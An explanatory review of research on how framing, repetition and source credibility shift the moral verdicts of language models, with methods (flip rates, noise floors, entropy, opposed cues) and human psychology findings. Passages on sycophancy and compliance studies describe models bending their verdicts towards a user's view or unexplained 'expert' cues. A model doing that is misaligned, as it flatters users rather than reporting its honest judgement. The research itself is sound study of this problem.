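# How Framing, Repetition and Source Credibility Change the Moral Judgements of Language Models

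## What counts as a shift in a moral judgement, and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, ordinary moral questions, for instance whether they were wrong to quarrel with a sister over a gift. A model cannot look into missing context (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*), so it judges the dilemma as the user presents it. Its answer can therefore change when the same events are described differently. Research on this problem covers, among other things, framing (especially framing that makes an outside group look dangerous), the repetition of a claim, and the credibility of whoever made it.

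A moral verdict is the answer a model or person gives to a moral question, as a label, a rating or a choice. Here is one invented everyday case in four versions, each ending with the question "Was that wrong?"

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Marta looks after the laundry room in her block of flats. For years people from the building next door have used it too, and they pay for each wash. A resident says the machines cannot cope with the extra washing. Last week Marta changed the lock without telling the neighbours. |
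| Out-group threat | Marta looks after the laundry room in her block of flats. For years outsiders from the building next door have been pushing into the place where our families live to use it too, and they pay for each wash. A resident says the machines cannot cope with the extra washing. Last week Marta changed the lock without telling the outsiders. |
| Repetition | As in the plain version, but the sentence with the resident's complaint appears three times. |
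| Expert source | As in the plain version, but the complaint comes from the engineer who services the machines. |

The threat version is an example of framing, which changes how a case is presented but not its stated facts. In both versions, the neighbours pay and Marta changes the lock. This type is called out-group threat framing because it presents a group the audience does not belong to as a danger to the audience's own group. Saying that a neighbour had stolen a coat would add a new fact and spoil the comparison. In practice, framing is hard to separate from new facts, because a word like "pushing" suggests conduct that the plain version never mentions.

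Repetition has two named effects in people. In the illusory truth effect, a statement seems truer to someone who has encountered it before. One repetition is enough, according to human studies cited in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). In the moral repetition effect, an act seems less wrong to someone who has encountered its description before. The two effects can oppose each other. Someone who hears an accusation five times ("Tom read his sister's diary") may become more certain that it is true but think the act less bad.

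The engineer's version changes source credibility, which is the degree to which an audience considers a claim's stated source expert and trustworthy. Schuster and colleagues distinguish presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about the source. A social cue is a related device that reports what an expert, a majority or the user thinks without giving reasons, such as "Most people say Marta did nothing wrong." If the cue reveals the user's own view, a shift towards it may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold.

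### Why the same prompt can give two answers

A prompt is the text that a user or researcher sends to a model. The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

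A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the only possible answers to Marta's case are "wrong" and "fine", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At a temperature of 0.4, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the same scores give probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11, and two runs will disagree about 19% of the time. Rates of self-disagreement from studies at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable, even for one model.

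At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, but in practice some remains. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated exactly at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. These percentages measure differences in text, and two differently worded answers may well give the same verdict.

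The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the problem mainly to changing server traffic, rather than to the common explanation that processors finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Users can't control how many other requests the server is handling.

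This matters more when the model is undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four small open models on general-knowledge questions and examined token probabilities directly. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially between runs, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. If the same holds for moral questions, a model is most likely to change its verdict without any change in the prompt on dilemmas where it is nearly split.

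Long answers add to the problem because each token constrains the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, minor rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. Researchers also can't always lower the temperature. GPT-5 does not let users set it, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, and the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Researchers therefore need repeated runs to find out how much an answer varies on its own. Anthropic recommends sampling several times to check consistency, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025).

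### Which shifts are errors

Asking a model for its moral view makes sense only if the answer reflects what *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) calls "some stable underlying judgment about the situation". But a change of verdict is not always a fault, because new facts about the situation can justify it.

New text matters only if it bears on the question, as a reliable witness's report does and a rewording does not. Suppose the probability that the laundry machines are overloaded is 50%. The engineer would report an overload nine times in ten if it were real and one time in ten if it were not, so the report raises the probability to 90%. A resident who would complain six times in ten if the overload were real and five times in ten if it were not raises it only to about 55%. Source credibility should amount to this difference in weight. If the engineer then repeats the report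 word for word, the probability stays at 90%, because the engineer would be just as likely to repeat a mistaken report as a correct one. A second, equally reliable engineer who inspects the machines independently and also reports an overload raises it to about 99%.

Repetition and agreement are easy to confuse because both can put a claim into the prompt twice. Schuster and colleagues separated them on factual questions. In one condition, the prompt showed the same table of information twice under one social media user's name. Two other conditions added a second source, either by showing the table twice under two different names or by showing it once with both names in the heading.

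For moral dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly distinguish edits that preserve the dilemma from edits that add to it. Inserting a remark about unusually warm weather should not change the verdict, and in their view neither should retelling the story in the third person. But an added sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" reports a pattern of behaviour. A harsher verdict afterwards could be a sensible response to that pattern or a response to the confessional tone, and their design cannot separate the two. They also concede that a retelling may subtly change how much agency or intention a reader sees in the narrator, so even the first group of edits may not fully preserve the dilemma.

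The engineer gave evidence about machines. Suppose the prompt instead reads, "A professor of ethics says Marta did nothing wrong." Is the professor's opinion evidence about whether Marta did wrong?

Philosophers disagree about whether moral testimony of this kind counts as evidence. Those who think it does point out that people take hard decisions to a friend whose judgement they respect, and that this seems sensible. If moral questions have better and worse answers, someone who has spent years comparing cases and looking for inconsistencies should find the better ones more often than chance. The professor's opinion would then be evidence for the same reason the engineer's report is, because the professor is more likely to hold it if Marta did nothing wrong than if she did.

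One reply is that nobody can check the professor's record. Anyone can compare the engineer's past reports with the machines that later broke down, but there is no agreed, independently established list of wrong acts against which to score a moral expert. Professional disagreement makes this worse. One professor judges acts by their consequences and another by duties that hold whatever the consequences, so the choice of expert may determine the verdict. If moral statements express attitudes and don't describe facts, as some people think, there may be nothing for the professor's opinion to be evidence of. Another objection is that a person who borrows a verdict does not understand why it is right. This objection is weaker than it looks here, because a verdict can probably be correct even if the person who borrows it lacks that understanding.

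The main question is whether anyone can recognise moral reliability without already agreeing with the expert's conclusions. Defenders of moral expertise can point to partial checks, such as consistency across cases or a talent for finding counterexamples that even opponents accept. These checks seem to provide some evidence, though much less than a list of broken machines. Both sides can also accept that some cases are mixed. A doctor who calls a treatment wrong may know that it hurts, in which case the moral opinion also conveys a fact.

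This dispute affects how language models should be scored. If expert moral opinion is evidence, a model that moves a little towards it is behaving well, and if it isn't, any movement is an error. The two views differ less in practice, because the cues in experiments often contain so little information. The mildest expert cue in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) attributes an answer to "several credible reviewers", with no names or reasons, and a model can't check that these reviewers exist. Neither side seems to have a reason to want a model to change its verdict in response to such a cue.

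Because moral questions have no answer key, Kim and Flanigan use the labels from ETHICS, a benchmark that designates an answer to each of its moral questions. They state that they do not treat these labels as objective moral truth, so "correct" in their results means "in agreement with the label". *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) objects to the habit in the wider literature of treating any departure from a model's first answer as capitulation. It also objects to single yield rates, which cannot show, for example, whether a model gives way gradually or only once pressure passes some threshold.

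A model can also change its verdicts rarely because it consistently applies a bad rule. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that, after training in moral argument, kept its verdicts when the researchers reordered the material. On a benchmark that presents conflicts from both parties' perspectives, it still sided with whichever party was narrating in 44.0% of cases, barely below the 45.3% before training.

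### Flips and the noise floor

A flip is a change in a model's verdict between two versions of the same item, and the flip rate is the share of items that flip. The noise floor is the rate at which a model changes its verdict when it is given the same prompt again.

In a hypothetical study, a researcher gives a model 100 dilemmas, once plain and once with a threat framing, and 24 verdicts flip. The researcher then runs the plain versions a second time, and 22 verdicts flip without any framing. The difference is only two, and with 100 dilemmas the figure of 24 has a margin of error of about eight either way, so the flip rate gives no sign that the framing had an effect. If only 4 verdicts had flipped in the second plain run, the same 24 would be strong evidence of an effect.

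The direction of flips can reveal an effect that their number alone does not. When one prompt is run twice, moves from "wrong" to "fine" should be about as common as moves back, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. If 23 of the 24 flips under the threat framing go from "wrong" to "fine", the framing has probably had an effect, even with a noise floor of 22. How far a verdict moves also matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use five labels (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict) and separately record whether a flip moves the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. A move from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault" counts as a flip but leaves the narrator blamed.

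Studies also differ in how they compute the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unedited dilemma three times and counted the dilemmas on which the three verdicts did not all match. This gives a higher figure than the flip rate from a single rerun. If a dilemma has an 80% chance of one label and a 20% chance of another, two runs disagree 32% of the time, while three runs fail to agree 48% of the time. When only two labels are possible, the second figure is always 1.5 times the first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's flip rates compare the verdict on an edited version with the most common of the three baseline verdicts, and in this example chance alone would produce such a flip about 26% of the time. An edit whose flip rate is slightly below a noise floor computed this way may therefore still have had an effect.

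In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measure choice rates, the share of many trials in which a model picks a given option. When they reran every baseline with fresh random draws, the rates moved by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. These changes are small because the rates average over many trials, so individual answers could still vary from one trial to the next.

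A finer measure of how settled a model is on one dilemma is normalised entropy:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave label $k$; a label that never appears contributes zero. The result is 0 if every run gives the same label and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all the labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed it with 15 runs and five labels on a random subset of 200 dilemmas. If 12 runs give "narrator at fault" and 3 give "no one at fault", then with natural logarithms −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) is about 0.500, and dividing by log 5, about 1.609, gives 0.31. If 14 runs gave one label and 1 gave another, the result would be 0.15.

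Researchers can compute entropy before they edit anything, so they can use it to predict which judgements will flip. In that study, dilemmas with higher entropy did flip more often. However, entropy does not depend on what the labels mean. A 12 to 3 split between "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault" also scores 0.31, although the model judges the narrator to be at fault in all 15 runs.

### Matched pairs and opposed cues

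All of this assumes that the two versions of an item differ in only one respect. Researchers call these a matched pair, and Marta's plain and threat versions are an example. Each dilemma serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that some dilemmas are harder than others. But the rewriting must not change anything else, which is a particular concern when another language model has done it. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% passed all five checks. The rest had slips such as an unwanted change of tone.

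The number of pairs limits what a study can find. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent model families on ten pairs of paraphrases, and each model gave consistent verdicts on nine or ten pairs. That is encouraging, but each pair accounts for ten percentage points, and the confidence intervals extend roughly 20 points either side.

When the edit in a matched pair adds a cue, the pair can't show whether the cue's content or its mere presence changed the judgement. Testing the opposite cue helps separate the two. Suppose a model calls Marta's act wrong in 50% of runs, in 65% when the prompt adds "Experts say it was wrong," and in 60% when it adds "Experts say it was fine" instead. Mentioning experts made the verdict harsher whichever opinion they held, so their opinion accounts for only a small part of the rise to 65%, which could be mistaken for deference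 to experts without the third rate.

Blandfort and colleagues build this check into every scenario, running it with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue turned towards option B. The effect of a cue towards an option is the choice rate for that option with the cue, minus the rate without it. A cue backfires when the model moves away from the option the cue favours, as it did with "Experts say it was fine." They also express shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it, because ten percentage points are harder to gain near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.41 in log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% is a shift of 2.50. The difference between the shifts towards A and towards B shows whether a model is easier to push one way than the other, which may well be true even of a model that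 chooses each option half the time without a cue. Kim and Flanigan also use opposed cues, sorted by whether they point towards the benchmark's label or away from it. They divide the compliance rate for one group by the rate for the other.

### Choices, ratings and free text

The form of the answer limits which shifts a study can detect. Forced choice makes the model pick a label or an option. This makes answers easy to score and flips easy to count, but it also produces verdicts that the model might not have given in a free response. Models may favour an option because of its position in the list, so careful researchers test both orders. Some researchers read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly instead of sampling an answer. Schuster and colleagues measure source preference this way, as the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names sources. They repeat the test with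 "Can't be answered" as a third option.

Ratings can detect shifts that don't change a model's label. If the average wrongness of Marta's act falls from 5.8 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, the rating shift is −0.6, but there may be no flips, since both numbers are on the "wrong" side of the middle. A model balanced between two labels can also flip after a change too small to show up in a rating. Ratings need their own noise floor, which is the movement between two runs of the same prompt. Truth ratings, such as answers to "How likely is it that the machines cannot cope?", are different from moral judgements. A model may rate the complaint as truer after the third repetition and still judge that Marta should have told the neighbours.

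Free text is closest to what a chatbot user sees, but its hedges and practical advice make it the hardest format to score. A person or another model has to label each answer. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, human annotators labelled 100 free-text answers, a sample weighted towards ambiguous cases. They agreed on 66.1% of the answers when using five labels and on 88.7% when judging only whether the answer blamed the narrator. Some apparent flips in free text will therefore be disagreements about how to read the answer.

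The role a prompt assigns can change the question the model is answering. Some experiments use the model as a simulated participant, prompting it to respond to a survey or experiment as a person would. If a simulated participant rates Marta's act as less wrong after the threat framing, the model may have changed its own verdict, or it may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that a person would change theirs.

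## Experiments on people: threat, repetition, sources and other people's opinions

To judge how well a simulated participant predicts people, we need to know how people react, which psychologists have measured for decades. Most of the shifts they report are small, and many are in attitudes or factual beliefs rather than moral verdicts.

Psychologists usually express a shift relative to how much the answers vary. The most common measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely ratings spread. If *d* is 0.5, a random member of the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with about 56% if *d* is 0.2 and 50% if there is no effect. When everyone rates both kinds of item, researchers often report *d<sub>z</sub>*, the average difference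 within a person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The same value of *d* and *d<sub>z</sub>* can represent quite different shifts, so comparisons between them are rough.

### Threat from an out-group

Stephan and Stephan (2000), in *An Integrated Threat Theory of Prejudice*, tried to explain hostility to other groups by the dangers people believe those groups pose. These can be realistic threats to their own group's safety, wealth or power, or symbolic threats to its values or way of life. Marta's residents perceive a realistic threat if they fear that the neighbours will wear out the machines, and a symbolic one if they fear that the neighbours will ignore the building's tradition of quiet Sundays. Because the theory is about perceived threat, the fear can lead to hostility even if the machines are fine. The original version also included anxiety about dealing with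 members of the other group, and negative stereotypes of them.

Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006) pooled 95 samples in *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes*. People who perceived more threat had more negative attitudes to the out-group, with correlations a little above 0.4 for both realistic and symbolic threat. These correlations are substantial for social psychology, but they don't show whether the perceived threat or the negative attitudes came first. Someone who already dislikes an out-group will probably be quicker to see it as a threat.

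Experiments can establish the direction of causation. In *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, Stephan, Renfro and colleagues (2005) gave participants different descriptions of an immigrant group. Attitudes were most negative when the description included both kinds of threat. However, a description in which immigrants compete for jobs makes a claim that the neutral description doesn't, so by the definition used here it adds new information as well as framing.

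Attitudes also differ from moral judgements about an act. A resident can resent the neighbours and still think that Marta should have told them about the lock. Even the 15-country experiment on populist framing by Bos and colleagues measured persuasion and political mobilisation, not approval of a harmful act.

The experiments that come closest to measuring moral approval of harm vary who does the harm or who suffers it. In *Social Identity and Perceptions of Torture* (2012), Tarrant, Branscombe and colleagues found that participants considered torture more morally justified when their own country's agents carried it out than when another country's did. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues asked Americans about military attacks that kill civilians as a foreseen side effect. Conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when the civilians were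 Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no significant difference. In another dilemma, about sacrificing one man to save many, liberals were more willing to sacrifice a man with a stereotypically white name than one with a stereotypically Black name.

Nationality and names don't seem to bear on whether a killing is permissible, so these differences look like bias. The torture result is a little less clear, because participants may have assumed that agents of a familiar government had better grounds for suspicion. That assumption would often be mistaken, but it is still an inference about the facts.

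In another experiment, Uhlmann and colleagues kept the case the same and changed the participants' state of mind. People first reminded of patriotism were more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths caused by American forces than people reminded of multiculturalism. This is close to an effect of framing on a moral verdict. But it relied on priming, in which a brief task is supposed to influence a later judgement without the participant noticing, and many well-known priming results have failed to replicate. None of these experiments described the same act by the same person in more alarming language, as the threat version of Marta's case does. The human benchmark for out-group threat framing is therefore weaker than the benchmarks for wording and repetition.

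### Gains, losses and the reliability of moral intuitions

The best-known framing experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this version, 72% of participants chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% now chose the certain option. (A careful reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions aren't quite equivalent.)

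This is a valence framing effect, a change in judgement that depends on whether a description gives the positive or the negative side of an outcome. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Among experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. Small studies with null results appeared to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. At that size, someone who reads the more favourable wording gives a more favourable judgement than someone who reads the other wording about 56% of the time.

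Philosophers care about this number because many of them rely on moral intuitions, which are judgements that seem right without a supporting argument. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the meta-analysts, had argued that framing effects show these intuitions to be unreliable. If wording can determine whether an act seems wrong but has no bearing on whether it is wrong, a person needs independent confirmation to be justified in believing that it is wrong.

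Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the argument works only if framing is sufficiently likely to determine people's intuitions, and that the experiments don't show this. If 60% of one group call an act wrong under one wording and 50% of another group do so under a second, the difference can be statistically significant even though the wording may have changed the answers of only one person in ten.

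The philosopher Joshua May similarly argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) criticised his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and added that framing would be a problem even if they were correct. One reason to agree with the second point is that people can't usually tell which of their judgements are affected. If one in ten of a shop's kitchen scales is badly wrong and they all look alike, a customer has some reason to check a scale before baking with it, and more reason when more is at stake. But even an unchecked scale is much better than a guess. So a low rate of framing effects supports caution about a particular intuition more than it supports giving up on intuitions in general.

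The crux depends partly on how many people would change their answer with the wording, which experiments that compare two groups can't show. In the example where 60% answer "wrong" under one wording and 50% under the other, at least 10 people in 100 would answer differently, but as many as 90 could, if 50 moved from "wrong" to "fine" and 40 moved the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, pointed out that all earlier work on moral framing had used separate groups. They gave both wordings to the same people for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

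Within-person experiments can underestimate the framing effect, because people who recognise a case may try to be consistent. When Uhlmann and colleagues gave liberals both versions of the sacrifice dilemma in turn, the name affected their first answer, and they then stuck to that answer in the second version. Testing a language model in separate conversations mostly avoids this problem, because the model has no record of the other version.

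### Repeated claims seem truer

In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of each statement in a second list, which mixes those statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and the new statements.

The most recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. The average effect was *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after a correction for the over-representation of small studies with large effects. (Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* adjusted for small samples.) An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, of studies up to 2006, gave 0.39 to 0.50, depending on the method. The true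 size varies a good deal between kinds of study, so 0.37 is a poor guide to any single case. For news headlines, which resemble accusations more than trivia statements do, the 2026 estimate was only 0.17.

The leading explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind handles something. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. This may be reasonable, because true things tend to come up more often than any particular falsehood. Another explanation, which can also be true, is that repetition links a statement's concepts more firmly in memory and makes the statement seem more coherent. Exact wording doesn't seem to be essential, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word and those repeated only in substance.

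In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference to the effect, whether participants received them before the first reading or before the test. Asking people to judge the truth of each statement when they first read it was associated with a smaller effect, of only 0.10. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, presented trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

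All of this concerns truth ratings. If repetition's only effect were to make an accusation seem truer, we might expect it to make the accused seem worse.

### Repeated wrongs seem less wrong

Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a fake headline if they had seen it before, even though they knew it was fake. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, found the same effect with a larger and newer set of headlines. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data.

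The effect extends beyond fake news. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants rated business misconduct, everyday wrongdoing and violations of basic moral norms. Participants judged an act less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read a description of it.

In these experiments, only minutes passed between readings. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether the effect also occurs in everyday life. For 15 days they texted five headlines a day to 607 American adults. Some headlines were invented reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. Participants replied to each text with a rating of how interesting the headline was, which gave them a reason to read it. On day 16 they rated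 eight of the invented headlines they had already received and eight new ones, on scales from 0 to 100. Counting this final survey, participants had seen each old headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

| Rating (0 to 100) | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How unethical the act was | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| How true the headline was | 47.33 | 51.12 |

Repetition made moral ratings about 1.5 points more lenient, with a *d<sub>z</sub>* of 0.12. If the differences within people follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 rated the repeated wrongs more leniently and 45 rated them more harshly. In Effron's laboratory experiments with similar headlines, the shift was about 3 points, with a *d<sub>z</sub>* of 0.25. People still judged acts such as slapping a baby to be wrong. Because the ratings were near the top of the scale, a shift of this size would change almost no answers on a forced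 choice between "wrong" and "not wrong".

Each further repetition counts for less. Pillai and colleagues found that unethicality ratings fell with the logarithm of the number of viewings:

$$\text{change in rating} = -0.80 \times \ln(\text{viewings})$$

According to this formula, the second viewing lowers the rating by about 0.55 points and the sixteenth by about 0.05. The total fall after 16 viewings is 2.2 points. Truth ratings rose on the same kind of curve, by 1.49 points for each unit of the logarithm, or about 4.1 points after 16 viewings. Repetition therefore changed people's beliefs about what happened more than their judgements of how bad it was.

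### Does anger explain it?

Effron's explanation is that people judge how wrong an act is partly by their own emotional reaction to it. The fifth report of a slapped baby makes a reader less angry than the first did, and the reader takes the weaker anger as a sign that the act is less wrong.

Pillai and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Participants reported 2.08 points less anger about the repeated headlines. Each point of anger went with 0.47 points of unethicality, so the path through anger accounts for about 0.97 points (2.08 × 0.47) of the estimated 1.43-point effect. Repetition also made the wrongs seem more common, and people tend to be more lenient about common behaviour, but this path accounted for only about 0.25 points.

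The mediation analysis is suggestive, but the same people rated anger and wrongness in the same survey, so they may have reported less anger because they had already come to see the act as less wrong. Another experiment by Effron gives stronger evidence because it changed the proposed cause directly. When participants were told to base their moral judgements on reason and not on emotion, the moral repetition effect disappeared, as it should if the effect depends on people consulting their feelings. The instruction may have had other effects too, such as making people apply an explicit rule to every item.

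Repetition makes reports of wrongdoing seem truer, and it also makes people judge the wrongdoing more leniently. The first effect seems to have neither caused nor prevented much of the second. Pillai and colleagues considered that a rise in perceived truth might make judgements harsher, because true wrongs may anger people more than fictional ones. In their data, the path through perceived truth instead made judgements slightly more lenient, by 0.08 points, but the link between perceived truth and wrongness was not itself statistically significant.

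If the moral repetition effect occurs in people because their anger fades, there is little reason to expect it in a language model, unless the model has an internal state that works like anger or has learned to imitate people who feel anger. The same problem arises if processing fluency explains the illusory truth effect. A model that shows either effect may do so for reasons that have no counterpart in the human experiments.

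*True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) tested how repetition affects judgements of positive stereotypes about real groups, such as "Italians are family-oriented". In the second experiment, 90 people rated how true each stereotype was, and another 90 rated how wrong it would be to apply it to a new member of the group. Seeing a stereotype once before, for two seconds, raised truth ratings from 63.2 to 65.6 and lowered wrongness ratings from 44.2 to 42.1 (*d<sub>z</sub>* = −0.27). The samples are small, and flattering stereotypes are nearly the opposite of threats. It would be useful to know whether repetition also makes a claim like "the neighbours are pushing in" more acceptable, since people who describe an out-group as a danger usually do so more than once.

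### Who is speaking

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article argued that an atomic-powered submarine was feasible. Its stated source was either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of readers whose opinion moved towards the article was about 23% with the trustworthy sources and under 10% with the untrustworthy ones. Readers learned the facts equally well in both cases.

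Four weeks later the advantage had disappeared, because agreement with the trustworthy sources had fallen and agreement with the untrustworthy ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people stop connecting a claim with its source before they forget the claim. Psychologists call the delayed rise for untrustworthy sources the sleeper effect.

Later research broadly confirmed that credible sources persuade more, but found conditions in which they don't. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might introduce a new final examination. The source's expertise mattered more than the quality of the arguments when the change would come too late to affect the students, and less when it would affect them personally. People seem to use credibility partly as a shortcut when they have no strong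 reason to think the matter through.

Credibility and repetition can also act together on one claim. In an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, German participants saw headlines in a layout like Facebook's, with the logo of a trustworthy news outlet, the logo of an invented, untrustworthy one, or no source. Some headlines were repeats. According to the review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, the combined effect of credibility and repetition on accuracy ratings in this research is robust.

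Repetition can make a claim seem less true when people have a clear sign that its source is unreliable. Ye and colleagues looked separately at studies in which participants learned that a source was unreliable, for instance that every statement in a certain voice was false. Repeated statements from such sources seemed less true than new ones, with an average effect of −0.73. That estimate rests on only 16 results, and the reversal may depend on whether people remember the source when they make the judgement. A model that has the claim and its source in the same prompt doesn't need to remember the source, so forgetting could not explain why it trusted an unreliable one.

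These experiments concern facts or policies. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) provides some evidence on whether credibility also matters for moral claims. The researchers gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice that ChatGPT had written for or against the sacrifice. Participants' verdicts moved towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. The researchers told other participants that the same advice came from a moral advisor, which seems to have made little difference.

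One interpretation is that credibility matters less for moral questions than for factual ones. But participants may have found the chatbot and the advisor about equally credible, and the arguments that came with the advice could have been persuasive regardless of who made them. A better test would give two groups the same moral verdict without arguments, and give one group good reason to distrust the source. So far, there is much stronger evidence that credibility changes people's factual beliefs than that it changes their moral verdicts.

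### What everyone else thinks

Outside the laboratory, people who hear of a scandal repeatedly usually hear of it from different sources, such as a newspaper, a colleague and a stranger online, and each new source is a sign that others care about it. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, proposed that this kind of repetition reduces condemnation by dulling the emotional reaction, but also increases it by making the act seem infamous.

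Five experiments with 3,939 people used three different sources for each repeated transgression. In three of the five, repetition reduced condemnation, so the dulling of people's feelings appeared to be the stronger effect. In another, the researchers also told participants that each repeated transgression had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled feelings but no longer reduced condemnation, which suggests that the two effects cancelled each other out.

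The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* gives the details of two of the experiments. When 1,003 British participants saw reports from different news outlets, repetition lowered unethicality ratings by 1.87 points out of 100. When 807 saw the same headline from different social media users, the ratings fell by 3.09 points. As the theory predicts, the falls were smaller on average than in Effron's earlier experiments, where repetition carried no sign of infamy. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and the 3.09 is almost identical to the earlier benchmark of 3.11. A few extra sources seem to add little infamy, though anger from a million strangers may add enough to affect moral judgements.

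Real opinion is often divided rather than uniformly negative. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people learn how others judged a case but not why. The study used 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person telling the story is at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and stated how confident they were. Some then saw the percentages of forum users who agreed and disagreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task about the dispute's topic. Everyone then judged the same dispute again.

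A judgement counted as weakened if the verdict changed or confidence fell. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group and 15.9% among people who saw how others' views were split. The control figure is a baseline for how often people waver without new information about others' views. The 15.9% includes people who kept their verdict but became less sure, so it is not the rate at which verdicts changed.

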